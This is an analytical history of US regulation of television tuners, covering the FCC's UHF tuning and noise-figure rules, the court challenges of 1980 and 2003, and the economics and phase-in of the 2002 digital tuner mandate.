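On most sets the VHF knob clicked into a fixed position for each of its twelve channels, while the UHF knob usually turned smoothly across all seventy, like a radio dial. UHF tuning was also more sensitive, so it was easy to overshoot. According to Mitsubishi, whose figures appear in the FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Reports* (1973), turning the fine-tuning control one degree shifted the frequency by about 30 kilohertz on VHF and 100 to 200 kilohertz on UHF.

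In 1970 the FCC required UHF tuning to be comparable to VHF tuning. The surviving wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *TV broadcast receivers* section, requires the two to offer about the same accuracy for about the same time and effort. A set with click stops for VHF channels needs at least six for UHF, and the UHF controls must be as large, legible and easy to reach as the VHF controls. Any tuning aid for VHF, such as a remote control, must work comparably well for UHF. The FCC phased the rule in by share of models: 10 percent from July 1, 1971, 40 percent in 1972, 70 percent in 1973 and all of them from July 1, 1974. Models new to the market after January 1, 1972 had to comply at once.

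The FCC said in 1973 that the industry's assurances of better UHF tuning after 1962 had "not borne fruit". It also doubted that manufacturers, who competed on price, would improve their tuners unless all of them had to. RCA had faced a similar problem in the 1950s, but its customers had no use for a UHF tuner where there were no UHF stations. By 1970 many cities had them, and a manufacturer could have charged extra for an easier dial if buyers cared enough. Either buyers did not, or they could not judge the dial until they had the set at home.

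Manufacturers next developed a tuner with a click stop for each of the 70 UHF channels, accurate to within 3 megahertz. Because a channel is 6 megahertz wide, the tuner could be off by half a channel, and the viewer would still have to correct it by hand. In November 1971 the FCC adopted a stricter standard for 1974, which it later postponed to 1975. By 1973 one supplier, General Instrument, had built over a hundred tuners accurate to within 1 megahertz. In a demonstration for the FCC's staff, sets with these tuners produced good black-and-white pictures on all 70 channels without any adjustment. They did the same in color with automatic frequency control, a circuit that corrects slight mistuning.

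No other supplier had a comparable product. Sarkes Tarzian, a rival, reported that 27 percent of its tuners came within 1 megahertz and 98 percent within 2. The set makers' association wanted the FCC to wait until two suppliers could meet the whole industry's needs. The FCC refused, because its tuning rules were meant to create a market for equipment that nobody yet mass-produced. But it also saw that an early deadline would either give General Instrument a monopoly or bring many requests for waivers. So it required tuners to come within 2 megahertz from July 1, 1975, and within 1 megahertz a year later.

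The improved tuner cost about 30 cents more, an increase of 5 to 8 percent, which implies that set makers paid roughly $4 to $6 for the whole UHF tuner. That is close to the $5 to $7 per set that the manufacturers' association had estimated in 1965 and well below the $10 that Webbink assumed. The $4 to $6 figure excludes installation and any retail markup, but it suggests that Webbink's estimate of the Act's cost was somewhat high.

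The FCC enforced these rules flexibly. When one supplier could not deliver enough tuners accurate to 3 megahertz, the agency granted waivers to set makers that would otherwise have had to stop production. In March 1973 it exempted Advent, a small company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was about to launch its first television, a $2,500 projection set. The set had click stops for VHF but a continuous UHF dial numbered at every fifth channel. According to the waiver (*Federal Communications Commission Reports*, 1973), Advent could get compliant tuners only by waiting 20 to 26 weeks or ordering at least 20,000, but it planned to build 1,000 sets in its first year. A large manufacturer could easily handle such a minimum order, so the rule was hardest on a newcomer.

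### Measuring noise

Once the viewer has found a station, the picture depends partly on how much electrical noise the tuner adds to the signal. Let *N* be the total noise at the receiver's output, and *N*₀ the part that comes from the thermal noise of a test antenna at a standard temperature. The noise figure in decibels (dB) is

*F* = 10 log₁₀(*N* / *N*₀)

A perfect tuner would add no noise and have a noise figure of 0 dB. A tuner that doubles the noise has a figure of 3 dB. Snow on the screen depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so halving the noise helps as much as doubling the signal. FCC commissioner James Quello (1978) told broadcasters that a 3 dB reduction in noise figure was equivalent to a 100 percent increase in transmitter power.

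| Noise figure | Total noise, as a multiple of thermal noise | Transmitter power for an equally clean picture (18 dB = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | 63 | 100 |
| 14 dB | 25 | 40 |
| 12 dB | 16 | 25 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 16 |
| 8 dB | 6.3 | 10 |

In *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tamm (1980) put the average noise figure at 14 to 18 dB for UHF tuners and 6 to 8 dB for VHF tuners. Because of this 6 to 12 dB difference, a UHF signal had to be 4 to 16 times as powerful as a VHF signal just to make up for the noisier tuner.

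Viewers notice small changes less than engineers do. The FCC estimated that a cut of 4 dB would lead about a third of viewers to rate the picture one grade better, for example "passable" instead of "marginal". The average viewer would see that much improvement only after a cut of 6 dB. (Tamm's opinion equates the 4 dB cut with a doubling of transmitter power, but the formula gives a factor of 2.5.)

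### From 18 decibels to 14, and the attempt at 12

The FCC's first limit on a UHF tuner's noise figure, under the 1962 Act, was 18 dB, and it applied to the worst set a manufacturer produced. In August 1975 the Council for UHF Broadcasting, a broadcasters' group, asked for 14 dB within six months, 12 within eighteen and 10 within thirty. It pointed out that European tuners already did better and blamed American manufacturers for competing on price alone. The manufacturers replied that European tuners let in a broad range of frequencies, while American ones needed a more selective input circuit to keep out other stations. Interference was a more serious problem in the United States because its UHF channels were more closely spaced than those in other countries.

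Quello thought manufacturers had little incentive to reduce noise, because customers saw snowier UHF pictures but did not know that the tuner was at fault. This problem differed from the deadlock of the 1950s. UHF now had both stations and viewers, but a buyer comparing two sets in a store could not tell which had the better tuner, so a manufacturer could not easily charge for an improvement.

In 1978 the Senate Appropriations Committee concluded that the aim of the 1962 Act "has not been realized". In a passage that Wald quotes, it said UHF television "remains sorely disadvantaged". The committee added $750,000 to the FCC's budget and told the agency to produce a plan by the end of the year for making UHF comparable to VHF, with target dates for steps such as reducing noise. The share of profitable UHF stations had roughly doubled during the decade, but the committee was judging UHF by parity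 with VHF, and UHF was still far behind.

Most homes had a UHF set by then, so a shortage of tuners cannot explain the finding. A set could technically receive a channel if its oscillator could reach the necessary frequency. To watch the channel, the viewer also had to be able to find it, the signal had to overcome the tuner's own noise, and the set had to reject other stations. Manufacturers could spend less on tuning controls, noise performance and selectivity and still sell an all-channel set. A television that tunes an encrypted ATSC 3.0 broadcast but cannot decrypt it has the same kind of defect.

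The FCC also set up a UHF Comparability Task Force to recommend improvements within two years. *Sweeping UHF Probes* reported that one of the task force's first questions was how much consumers would pay for technical equality between the bands. This question would have been more useful before Congress passed the 1962 Act.

In August 1978 the FCC cut the limit to 14 dB for models that entered production after October 1, 1979, and for all sets made after October 1, 1981. It then set a limit of 12 dB for new designs after October 1, 1982, and for all sets by October 1, 1984. The gaps between the dates reflected the industry's three-year redesign cycle. The FCC also relaxed the test slightly, requiring 97.5 percent of the sets in each model to meet the limit instead of every one.

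The FCC had little evidence that tuners could meet a 12 dB limit. Texas Instruments, which the FCC had hired to design a better tuner, first claimed that 10 dB was feasible with existing components, but its own expert later recommended going no lower than 14 dB. An FCC engineer, Lawrence Middlekamp, told the commissioners that the company had never supplied a tuner that met even 12 dB. Another, Paul Fox, said that to get there "we're really going to have to pull some rabbits out of the hat". The chairman, Charles Ferris, conceded that the commissioners were dealing in "elements of faith rather than fact". Two commissioners dissented, including Robert E. Lee, who had campaigned for UHF for years and called the 12 dB figure wishful thinking.

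### The 1980 case

The manufacturers' association challenged the 12 dB limit, but not the 14 dB limit, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The dispute was over what Congress meant by "adequately receiving". Both sides agreed that a token tuner was not adequate and that the FCC could tighten its standard as technology improved. They disagreed about whether the FCC could require an improvement that the industry had not yet achieved.

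Tamm, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that it could not. Congress had struck "minimum performance standards" from the bill and had accepted "adequately" only after Minow promised to seek adequate reception and "not the best possible capability". Minow had also promised standards in line with the average UHF receiver then on the market. The House committee had tied the required performance to "the normal state of receiver development at the time". The FCC could therefore demand only what manufacturers could already do, and success in a laboratory was not enough to prove that they could do it. The standard had to be commercially feasible alongside the FCC's other requirements for sets and broadcasting.

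The court vacated the 12 dB limit because of the FCC's own admissions. The FCC had said that manufacturers needed to combine a 12 dB noise figure, no increase in interference and a reasonable cost, but could at the time achieve any two only by giving up the third. A manufacturer could easily build a cheap 12 dB tuner that let in more interference, and the FCC acknowledged that in many places such a tuner would spoil pictures that were then good. A rule on noise alone could thus have made some viewers' reception worse. It could also have hurt the band as a whole, because the FCC kept certain UHF channels apart to protect sets from interference, and its chief engineer wanted to relax those restrictions.

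In her dissent, Wald stressed another part of the House report, which said that buyers should "in fact get comparable reception" from UHF and VHF stations. It also called a set that could not receive all channels effectively "a fraud on the public". She thought the FCC could require any standard needed for effective and comparable reception if manufacturers could meet it with reasonable effort. She noted that Minow's promise, taken literally, would freeze the standard at the performance of the average 1962 set. The majority had not gone that far, but she thought its rule still left progress to the industry, with the FCC stepping in only if manufacturers stopped making improvements for a long time.

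She also disputed the facts. Of the 621 sets covered in a 1977 FCC memorandum, 169 (27 percent) had a maximum noise figure of 12 dB or less, and General Instrument said its tuners consistently achieved this. The FCC had set no standard for rejecting interference, so she saw no basis for saying that a 12 dB tuner would fall short of one. The agency had also promised to revise the timetable if its forecast proved wrong.

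The 169 sets show that 12 dB was physically possible, but not that manufacturers could meet a limit covering 97.5 percent of the sets in every model. Wald's point about interference is stronger as a legal argument than as an engineering one, because viewers would have suffered from a less selective tuner whether or not the FCC had a standard for it. The record on flexibility is mixed, because the written order allowed for changes but Ferris had said at the open meeting that there would be no waivers.

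The majority's test would probably also have endangered the FCC's earlier tuning rules. In 1971 the agency adopted an accuracy standard before any supplier had shown it could be met, then adjusted the dates as tuners appeared. By 1973 it at least had working samples from General Instrument, but in 1978 it had no tuner that combined low noise, good interference rejection and a reasonable price. After 1980 it could make slower manufacturers catch up with what was commercially feasible, but it could no longer set a deadline for technology that did not yet exist. The same court considered the decision again in 2003, when it reviewed the digital tuner order.

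### The limit after 1980

The industry soon came close to meeting the standard that the court had struck down. In November 1982, a month after the first 12 dB deadline would have passed, the FCC proposed the limit again. *UHF Noise Figure* (Quello, 1982) reported the staff's estimate that about 60 percent of manufacturers, with about 80 percent of the market, would already comply.

Quello's opponents argued that this made a limit unnecessary. He replied that one could say the same about speed limits, that the rule would stop manufacturers from slipping back, and that it could not be much of a burden if most of them already met the standard. Opponents also said that the average viewer would not notice a 2 dB improvement. The FCC's estimates support that claim, although Quello was right that the full reduction from 18 dB was significant. Some suggested requiring only that a set's UHF noise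 figure come within 2 dB of its VHF figure. Quello objected that a manufacturer could then comply by making its VHF tuner worse, which might be cheaper than improving UHF.

The 1982 figures suggest that the FCC's forecast had been reasonable, and to that extent they support Wald, but they do not show that the industry needed a 12 dB rule, because most of it reached that level without one in force. Quello credited the FCC, saying that the market had been "virtually indifferent" to noise until the agency acted. The 14 dB limit, and two years in which manufacturers had to plan for 12 dB, may well have pushed them to reduce noise. But Quello himself had written in 1978 that advances in semiconductors were gradually lowering it anyway. In crediting the FCC, Quello did not say whether the quieter sets rejected interference as well as the old ones, which had been the hard part.

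The new proposal seems not to have been adopted. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) still set the limit at 14 dB for 97.5 percent of the sets in a model. It also required a set's average UHF sensitivity to come within 8 dB of its VHF sensitivity. The FCC stopped collecting manufacturers' noise reports in 1996, after a proceeding in which the only commenter was the manufacturers' association that had asked for the change. In *UHF Noise Figure Performance Measurements* (1996), the agency said it expected compliance to continue without the reports.

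Neither limit applied to digital reception, for which the Code requires only a usable picture and sound. In December 2025 the FCC voted to remove both, which it described in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) as analog provisions that were "no longer relevant". They were gone from the Code by June 2026, but the requirement that UHF channels be as easy to tune as VHF ones remains.

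## The digital tuner order of 2002 and the court case that upheld it

For forty years the FCC used the 1962 Act mainly to help UHF. In August 2002 it applied the Act to digital broadcasts, which used the same channels as analog television but which analog sets could not display.

### Why digital broadcasts needed a new tuner

An analog station varies its signal continuously, and the set turns those variations more or less directly into brightness, color and sound. A digital station sends a stream of bits. Under the American standard, which the FCC adopted in 1996 and which is now known as ATSC 1.0, the transmitter switches the signal among eight levels according to the data. The receiver has to identify each level, correct errors, separate the picture data from the sound data and decompress both. An analog set could tune to the right frequency but had no circuits for those other steps. The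 term "digital tuner" came to cover the decoding circuits as well as the tuner itself.

Adding digital reception to a set was harder than adding UHF. Thomson, the country's leading television maker, pointed out that UHF had required only a wider tuning range and some basic performance rules, whereas digital reception took many new components and chips. Its comments appear in the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2002), which announced the digital mandate. Under that order, even a cheap set had to handle every picture format in the standard. It had to decode a high-definition broadcast and reduce the picture to fit its screen, though it did not have to display high definition. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm working for the broadcasters, estimated that the extra parts cost about twice as much in a low-end set as in a high-end one, which already had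 some of the necessary memory and processing.

A buyer could get digital broadcasts with either a set that had a built-in tuner or a digital monitor and a separate set-top box (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

The government wanted to finish the switch to digital because analog television wasted frequencies. It occupied more than 400 megahertz, enough for 68 channels, but broadcasters could use only a few of them in any one area without interference. Judge Roberts wrote in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003) that digital stations could sit on neighboring channels, so television would eventually need much less space. The FCC could then give the rest to emergency services and wireless companies. In the meantime, it gave each station a second channel for digital broadcasts, and the station would return one of the two when analog service ended.

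In 1997 the FCC set the end of 2006 as the target for ending analog broadcasts. Congress soon wrote that date into law, but allowed a station to get an extension if 15 percent or more of the television households in its market could not receive digital programs. A household counted as able to receive them if it had a digital tuner or subscribed to a cable or satellite service that carried the digital channels. Each household that put off buying a tuner therefore made an extension more likely, and an extension meant a longer wait for whoever was due to get the frequencies.

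### From the market to a mandate

The FCC at first expected demand to bring digital tuners to market without a rule, but by January 2001 it had begun to doubt this. In a notice in the Federal Register (2001), it said digital receivers were not selling in the volume a rapid transition required, and asked whether a mandate could raise production enough to lower prices. It suggested starting with perhaps 20 percent of each manufacturer's models of 32 inches and above, because the parts still cost too much for small sets. The Consumer Federation of America had already warned the agency that a mandate might price poorer buyers out of the market, and that the transition would not finish on time without more digital programs.

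Most of the commissioners found the sales figures for 2001 persuasive. By 2002 almost a third of stations were transmitting in digital, and their signals reached more than 86 percent of the nation. But in 2001 Americans bought only 128,845 set-top digital tuners and 70,295 sets with built-in digital tuners, a total of about 200,000 tuners for 105 million television households, or 0.2 percent. Including tuners sold in earlier years would raise the share, but it would still be tiny. Set-top boxes still generally cost $500 or more, and only seven manufacturers sold sets with built-in tuners.

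TWICE, a trade magazine, reported that leaders of the commerce committees in both houses of Congress had also written to the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, urging him to speed up the transition. Powell had proposed a voluntary plan in April 2002, but among manufacturers only Thomson and Zenith had shown much willingness to add digital tuners without a rule.

On August 8, 2002, the FCC voted three to one to require digital tuners in new television sets of 13 inches and above, and in VCRs and other devices that receive broadcasts. The requirement would take effect in stages from July 2004 to July 2007, reaching the smallest and cheapest sets six months after the target date for ending analog service. The FCC accepted this delay to give tuner prices time to fall.

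The FCC set no limit on a digital tuner's noise figure, preferring to rely on competition. Broadcasters wanted a limit consistent with the agency's own channel plan, which assumed 7 dB on UHF. The limit for analog sets was 14 dB. In the FCC's field tests, the newest digital receivers worked at 97 percent of locations with an antenna 30 feet high and at 85 percent with one 7 feet high. An analog set gave an acceptable picture at 66 and 27 percent, respectively. Those results were reassuring only about the receivers then on sale, most of which were expensive. TV Technology's *FCC Mandates DTV Tuners* suggested that manufacturers might now fit the cheapest tuner they could, knowing that most viewers would never use it. Minow had made much the same prediction about UHF in 1962.

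### Was it the same deadlock?

The FCC took its main argument from the Senate's 1962 account of UHF. It argued that people would not buy digital receivers until stations offered attractive digital programs, and that stations had no reason to offer them without an audience. Requiring the receivers would create that audience and give stations a reason to offer the programs.

The comparison with UHF is weaker than the FCC suggested. In the 1950s a UHF station could stay off the air until enough homes had tuners, but in 2002 digital stations were already broadcasting because the government had ordered broadcasters to build them. People could already watch those broadcasters' programs in analog, so a digital tuner mostly gave a household a better picture of the same stations, whereas a UHF tuner in Albany had given it more stations.

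Sales of digital-ready monitors were the most revealing evidence, but they fit more than one explanation. Americans bought more than 1.3 million of them in 2001. These sets could display digital programs but could not receive them over the air. The FCC took this to show that people wanted digital television and that manufacturers were not giving them the means to receive it. But owners could have bought a separate tuner box, and fewer than one box was sold for every ten sets. The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the manufacturers' trade group, thought people were buying the sets to watch DVDs and satellite channels. Buyers who had just spent a large sum on a screen evidently did not think broadcasts were worth another $500. Better programs might have changed their minds, as the FCC believed, or they might have been content without digital broadcasts.

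The case for coordination was stronger on cost. Suppose a tuner costs $200 when factories make a few thousand and $60 when they make millions, and each household values it at $100. Nobody buys at $200, so production stays low and the price stays high, although everyone would gain if all bought together. Broadcasters told the FCC that no manufacturer would put tuners in most of its sets for fear that rivals would undercut it, the same problem RCA had faced. In a statement included in HDTV Magazine's *FCC Introduces Plan for DTV Tuners* (2002), Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy similarly said that a mandate would let manufacturers compete on a level playing field.

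She also gave a reason that does not depend on a deadlock. She wrote that the transition had never been a marketplace one, because Congress had mandated it in order to recover the frequencies. This externality argument is probably the best justification for the rule. Someone content with analog television had no reason to pay for a tuner so that a fire department or a telephone company could use the channel.

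The broadcasters' own evidence indicated, however, that a tuner mandate alone would not bring most markets to the 85 percent mark by 2006. Arthur D. Little predicted that digital receivers would reach 8.5 percent penetration by 2006 if the market were left alone and 65 percent under a phased mandate, rising to 85 percent in 2007. The forecast assumed that all new sets would be covered by 2006, a year earlier than under the FCC's mandate. Even for that faster schedule it was optimistic, since UHF had needed five years of compulsory tuners to go from a tenth of homes to just over half.

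Cable might have come closer to meeting the statute's test for the digital transition, because about 85 percent of households subscribed to cable or satellite and would count as soon as their service carried the digital channels. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin* (2002), Martin thought the costs of a rule about broadcast tuners alone outweighed the benefits. In the full text that HDTV Magazine printed, he argued that every buyer would pay, while only the 15 percent or so without cable or satellite would really benefit. He wanted a single standard for digital cable, so that equipping a set to receive both cable and broadcasts would cost about as much as adding the broadcast tuner alone. The FCC answered that most cable systems still carried few digital broadcasts, and that it could make progress on tuners while it worked on cable. That was a fair answer, but it did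 not explain why set buyers should pay for broadcast tuners, which fewer of them needed than digital cable reception.

### What the FCC expected a tuner to cost

All the forecasts began from an extra cost of around $200 a set, but they diverged widely after that.

| Source | Extra cost at first | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | $200 | No fall "for the foreseeable future" |
| Thomson | $250 to the manufacturer | $60 to the manufacturer, or about $75 in the shops, by 2007–2008 |
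| Motorola | About $200 | About $50 by 2006, if most sets had tuners |
| Arthur D. Little, for the broadcasters | $169 to $180 | $15 to $16 by 2006 under a phased mandate |
| Zenith | None given | About the same as an analog tuner by 2007 |

Several of these firms had something to gain, including Zenith, which held a key patent on the technology and would collect royalties. The CEA represented companies that would have to redesign their products. Its forecast was the least plausible, because the price of almost every other electronic component had fallen with time and volume, and even Thomson, which opposed the mandate, predicted a steep decline.

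Arthur D. Little's figures also undercut the claim that a mandate was needed to make tuners cheap. The firm expected the extra cost to fall to between $35 and $38 by 2006 without one. More than four-fifths of the fall expected with a mandate would therefore have happened anyway, and the mandate would have taken off about another $20. The CEA's consultants thought even this estimate was too favorable to a mandate, because Arthur D. Little had ignored the sales that manufacturers would lose when prices rose.

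The FCC concluded that the likely price increases were "within an acceptable range". At $50 to $75 a set and 25 million sets a year, buyers would pay roughly $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion annually. The FCC put no dollar value on the frequencies or any other benefit, so it had no figure to compare with that cost. It also noted that the prices of large sets were falling by $100 to $800 a year, which might hide the cost of the tuner, though buyers would still pay it. Powell repeated an old mistake when he cited the fall in set prices after 1962 as proof that UHF tuners had cost little; Webbink had objected to similar reasoning in 1970.

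Powell also criticized the CEA's alternative, which was to let people who wanted digital broadcasts buy a box. Why, he asked in effect, would anyone concerned about cost prefer a $500 box to a $200 tuner? The answer is that only some people would need the box. Let *t* be the cost of a built-in tuner, *b* the cost of a box, and *s* the share of new sets on which people would watch broadcasts. The mandate costs *t* for every set sold, while boxes cost an average of *sb*, so the mandate is cheaper only if

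*s* > *t* / *b*

At Powell's prices, *s* would have to exceed 40 percent for tuners to be cheaper than boxes. The FCC's figures suggest that it was about 30 percent, since some 81 million of the country's 267 million sets had no cable or satellite connection, including 34.5 million second and third sets in homes that subscribed. Boxes would therefore have been cheaper in 2002. For 2006, Arthur D. Little expected a box to cost $218 without a mandate. At that price, the threshold would be 7 percent using the firm's own tuner forecast of $16, 23 percent using Motorola's of $50 and 34 percent using Thomson's of $75. The manufacturers' forecasts put the threshold on either side of 30 percent, so on cost alone the choice was close. This comparison leaves out any gain from releasing the frequencies sooner, which was the main purpose of the rule.

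### What tuners came to cost

By mid-2005, a year after the rule took effect for the largest sets, the extra cost had roughly halved. TV Technology's *FCC Puts Tuners on Deck* put it at about $100 a set. The FCC's June 2005 notice, *DTV Tuner Requirements*, reports that the chipmaker Zoran estimated $80 to $100 at retail and expected the figure to fall dramatically with volume. Another chipmaker, ATI, said the mandate was raising volumes and squeezing prices. In TV Technology's *Vendors Chip in To Advance DTV*, its marketing director said, "Price pressures have been intense."

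The burden on small sets was still heavy. In 2005 the CEA warned that an early deadline would double the price of a typical 13-inch television, according to TV Technology's *FCC Accelerates Tuner Deadline, All Right*. That was plausible for a set that sold for little more than $100, although the CEA had been wrong in 2002 when it expected costs not to fall.

After 2007 almost every new television had a digital tuner, so shoppers could no longer compare similar sets with and without one. Converter boxes, which let an analog set show digital broadcasts, give a rough idea of what a tuner cost. Manufacturers had promised a $50 box for nearly a decade, but shortly before the government began subsidizing them, a new box still cost more than $200, according to TV Technology's *Boxed thinking*. Under the subsidy program, boxes sold for $40 to $75, according to the Pacific Research Institute. A box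 also needs a case, a power supply and a remote control, so the same circuits inside a television probably cost less.

The forecasts of $50 to $75 from Motorola and Thomson therefore look reasonable, and perhaps a little high. Arthur D. Little's forecast of $16 by 2006 was almost certainly too low, since the price would have had to fall by about four-fifths in eighteen months. TWICE reported that LG Electronics, Zenith's parent company, had predicted the mandate would bring digital tuners down to about the price of analog ones within three years. That also seems to have been optimistic, at least on timing.

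Cheap converter boxes also made a mandate harder to justify on cost. If people watched broadcasts on 30 percent of new sets and a box cost $40 to $75, requiring a tuner in every new set saved money only if each tuner cost less than about $12 to $22. But the boxes might have cost more without the chips that manufacturers were already making for the mandate.

Furchtgott-Roth (2015), in *The FCC's ATSC Tuner Rules Are No Longer Economically Necessary*, pointed out that the tuner rule remained in force years after the switch to digital, although the vast majority of households did not watch broadcasts over the air. As with UHF, because the rule stayed in place, nobody found out how many buyers would have chosen the tuner if it had been optional.

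### The manufacturers go to court

The CEA petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington on October 11, 2002, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register. A three-judge panel unanimously upheld the order a year later. John Roberts, who became Chief Justice of the United States in 2005, wrote the opinion.

The main question was whether a law passed to rescue UHF gave the FCC any power over digital reception. At the time, courts decided such questions under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the point. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted any permissible interpretation by the agency.

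The Act's text favored the FCC because it covers all television frequencies and does not mention UHF or any transmission technology. The CEA conceded that the Act appeared on its face to let the FCC do whatever was necessary for sets to receive all broadcasts adequately. But it complained that the agency relied almost entirely on a literal reading, a complaint Roberts called "not the most damning criticism when it comes to statutory interpretation".

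The CEA relied instead on the legislative history. The 1962 committee reports discuss UHF at length, and nobody in Congress then was thinking of digital television. Roberts accepted that UHF had been the immediate concern, but he pointed out that Congress could have solved that problem with a law about UHF channels and had chosen broader words. He reasoned that when a statute covers a situation its drafters did not foresee, that shows breadth rather than ambiguity. The CEA also cited the 1980 decision on tuner noise, but that case concerned how good reception had to be, and the judges had not considered whether the Act applied only to analog signals.

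The manufacturers had made a better textual argument to the FCC. They said that frequency and format are different things, so a set that can tune every channel receives "all frequencies" even if it cannot display every broadcast. The FCC called this reading absurd because the Act was meant to give viewers sets they could watch, and Congress had added "adequately" to ensure usable reception. The FCC's answer is persuasive about the law's purpose. Roberts did not address the argument separately, and he hardly needed to after the CEA's concession.

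The CEA had also pointed out that in 1992 the FCC wrote that the Act "does not mandate" sets able to receive both analog and digital signals. But the Act lets the FCC decide whether to use its power, so this statement was consistent with the agency's 2002 position that the Act allowed it to require such sets. Later statutes on closed captions and on the V-chip, which lets parents block programs, required the FCC to keep its rules up to date with new video technology, while the 1962 Act did not. The FCC replied that it could update a rule even if it had no duty to do so.

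### The 85 percent objection and the cost estimates

An agency must not act arbitrarily even when it has the authority to act, and the CEA argued that the order was arbitrary in three ways.

It first argued that there was no shortage to cure, because shops already offered 17 models of set-top tuner and 23 of integrated set. Roberts replied that the problem was the public's reluctance to buy them, and cited the 0.2 percent figure. "The Commission is not crying wolf," he wrote. Low sales showed that the transition was behind schedule, but not whether buyers were waiting for better programs or had no interest in digital broadcasts. The court did not have to settle that question, because it was only reviewing the FCC's judgment.

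The CEA also argued that 85 percent of households had cable or satellite and would pay for a tuner they would not use. Roberts accepted that many would, but held that this was no defect. The Act rested on the premise that the FCC could "impose costs on consumers for features they do not want". He held that an agency could make cable subscribers help pay for lower tuner prices for everyone else, particularly when Congress had ordered the transition. He added that subscribers would also benefit, because a digital tuner was then the only way many of them could receive digital broadcasts.

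He also noted that a subscriber could avoid the cost by buying a monitor with no broadcast tuner. The Act covers only devices that can receive broadcasts, so the mandate in effect banned only sets that could receive analog broadcasts but not digital ones. This exemption answers much of the CEA's objection in principle, but it was less useful in 2002, when the FCC did not know when, or if, televisions built only for cable or satellite would come on the market. The exemption also gave manufacturers a way around the rule. In *DTV Tuner Requirements* (2005), an order issued that November under the same title as the June notice, the FCC expressed concern that too early a deadline for small sets might lead some manufacturers to remove broadcast reception. Viewers who relied on an antenna would then have had fewer sets to choose from.

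The court came closest to siding with the manufacturers on costs. The FCC had received widely different estimates and had done little to test them. Roberts wrote that its analysis was "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but met the minimum standard. The agency had good reason to reject both the CEA's unsupported forecast that costs would not decline and the broadcasters' estimate of $16, which rested on a flawed method. The remaining estimate, $50 to $75, came from companies that made the equipment. Roberts attributed this range to three manufacturers, but in the FCC's order only Motorola and Thomson gave figures within it, and Zenith's forecast was lower.

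He also observed that the CEA had never pointed out possible biases in the other companies' estimates. Its spokesman had done so to reporters in August 2002, saying that a mandate "contributes to the bottom line" at Zenith, but a court reviews the record before the agency, and remarks to the trade press could not replace evidence in that record. The estimates proved fairly accurate, but the decision established only that the FCC had a rational basis for its forecast. The judges expressly declined to weigh the costs and benefits themselves.

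The same court later set a limit on the FCC's power over receivers. In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, Judge Edwards (2005) held that the agency could not regulate what a set does with a program after receiving it.

### The end of *Chevron*

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and Roberts again wrote the opinion. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but they can no longer accept its interpretation merely because the law is unclear and the interpretation is reasonable.

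*Loper Bright* did not undo the digital tuner decision. The Supreme Court said that earlier rulings made under *Chevron* remain binding precedent, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not in itself a reason to overturn them. The tuner case would probably have come out the same way without deference, since Roberts had found the text clear and spent only a few lines on whether the FCC's reading was permissible. *Loper Bright* also did not change the Administrative Procedure Act test that the FCC's cost estimates had barely passed. Courts still apply that test with considerable deference to an agency's forecasts and policy choices.

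The change would matter if the FCC tried to extend the Act further. For example, it might require sets to receive a second digital standard on frequencies they can already tune, or decide that "adequately receiving" a broadcast includes being able to decrypt it. The 2003 decision would help the agency on the first point, because Roberts refused to tie the Act to one transmission technology, but it has little bearing on the second. In either case, the FCC would now have to convince the judges that its reading of the Act was the best one. A manufacturer could also bring its case in the federal appeals court for the region where it is headquartered, and judges outside Washington would not be bound by the 2003 decision.

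## Phasing in and enforcing the digital tuner rule, 2004 to 2008

The FCC phased in the digital tuner rule by television screen size. In 2005 it brought the later deadlines forward and added the smallest sets, which it had originally exempted. The fractions in the table apply to the sets that each company imported or shipped between states.

| Equipment | Original schedule | Schedule after the 2005 changes |
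|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and over | Half by July 1, 2004; all by July 1, 2005 | No change |
| 25 to 36 inches | Half by July 1, 2005; all by July 1, 2006 | Half by July 1, 2005; all by March 1, 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | All by July 1, 2007 | All by March 1, 2007 |
| Video recorders and other devices without a screen | All by July 1, 2007 | All by March 1, 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | Exempt | All by March 1, 2007 |

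The FCC applied the rule to large sets first because a tuner added proportionally less to their price. A $100 tuner adds 5 percent to the price of a $2,000 television but doubles the price of a $100 one. In a notice adopted in January 2005, *Requirements for Digital Television Receiving Capability* (2005), the FCC also said it expected volume production for large sets to make tuners cheaper by the time small sets needed them.

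Sets of 25 inches and over made up 57 percent of sales in 2004 (17.4 million of 30.6 million), so manufacturers would be making millions of tuners before the last stage began. But manufacturers told the FCC that small sets would use different tuners from large ones, so the savings from producing at that volume probably carried over to small sets only in part.

### Two versions on the same shelf

From July 2004, 50 percent of each company's large sets had to have a digital tuner. Four months later, the CEA and a retailers' group, the Consumer Electronics Retailers Coalition, asked the FCC to drop the same requirement for medium sets (25 to 36 inches), due to take effect in July 2005. They said the 50 percent rule was slowing the spread of digital tuners.

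Shops were selling similar sets with and without a digital tuner, and customers typically bought the cheaper one. Panasonic, Philips and Sharp told the FCC that most buyers got their programs from cable or satellite and thought they could do without the tuner. The rule did not bind retailers, who ordered what customers wanted. Retailers also expected manufacturers to ration sets without tuners to keep them to half the total, so they had reason to order too many of those sets and to order them early. They had as much reason to hold back on ordering sets with tuners, because a manufacturer left with too many might later cut the price.

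If a manufacturer sells two versions of a set that differ only in the tuner, buyers will choose the one with the tuner if they value it at more than the price difference. For half of all buyers to do so, the difference can be no higher than the tuner's value to the median buyer. Most buyers had cable or satellite, so that value was probably close to zero, and the manufacturer would have to charge almost the same for both versions. If the tuner cost $100, the manufacturer would have to add about $50 to the price of each version, so retailers who expected this had good reason to wait.

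A manufacturer could avoid some of the difficulty by putting tuners in its most expensive models, where they would be one feature among many, but it could not decide by itself how many of those models would sell. The FCC had also phased in its 1970 rule on UHF tuning by percentages, but of models rather than sets. A manufacturer could meet that target when it designed its product line, regardless of what customers bought.

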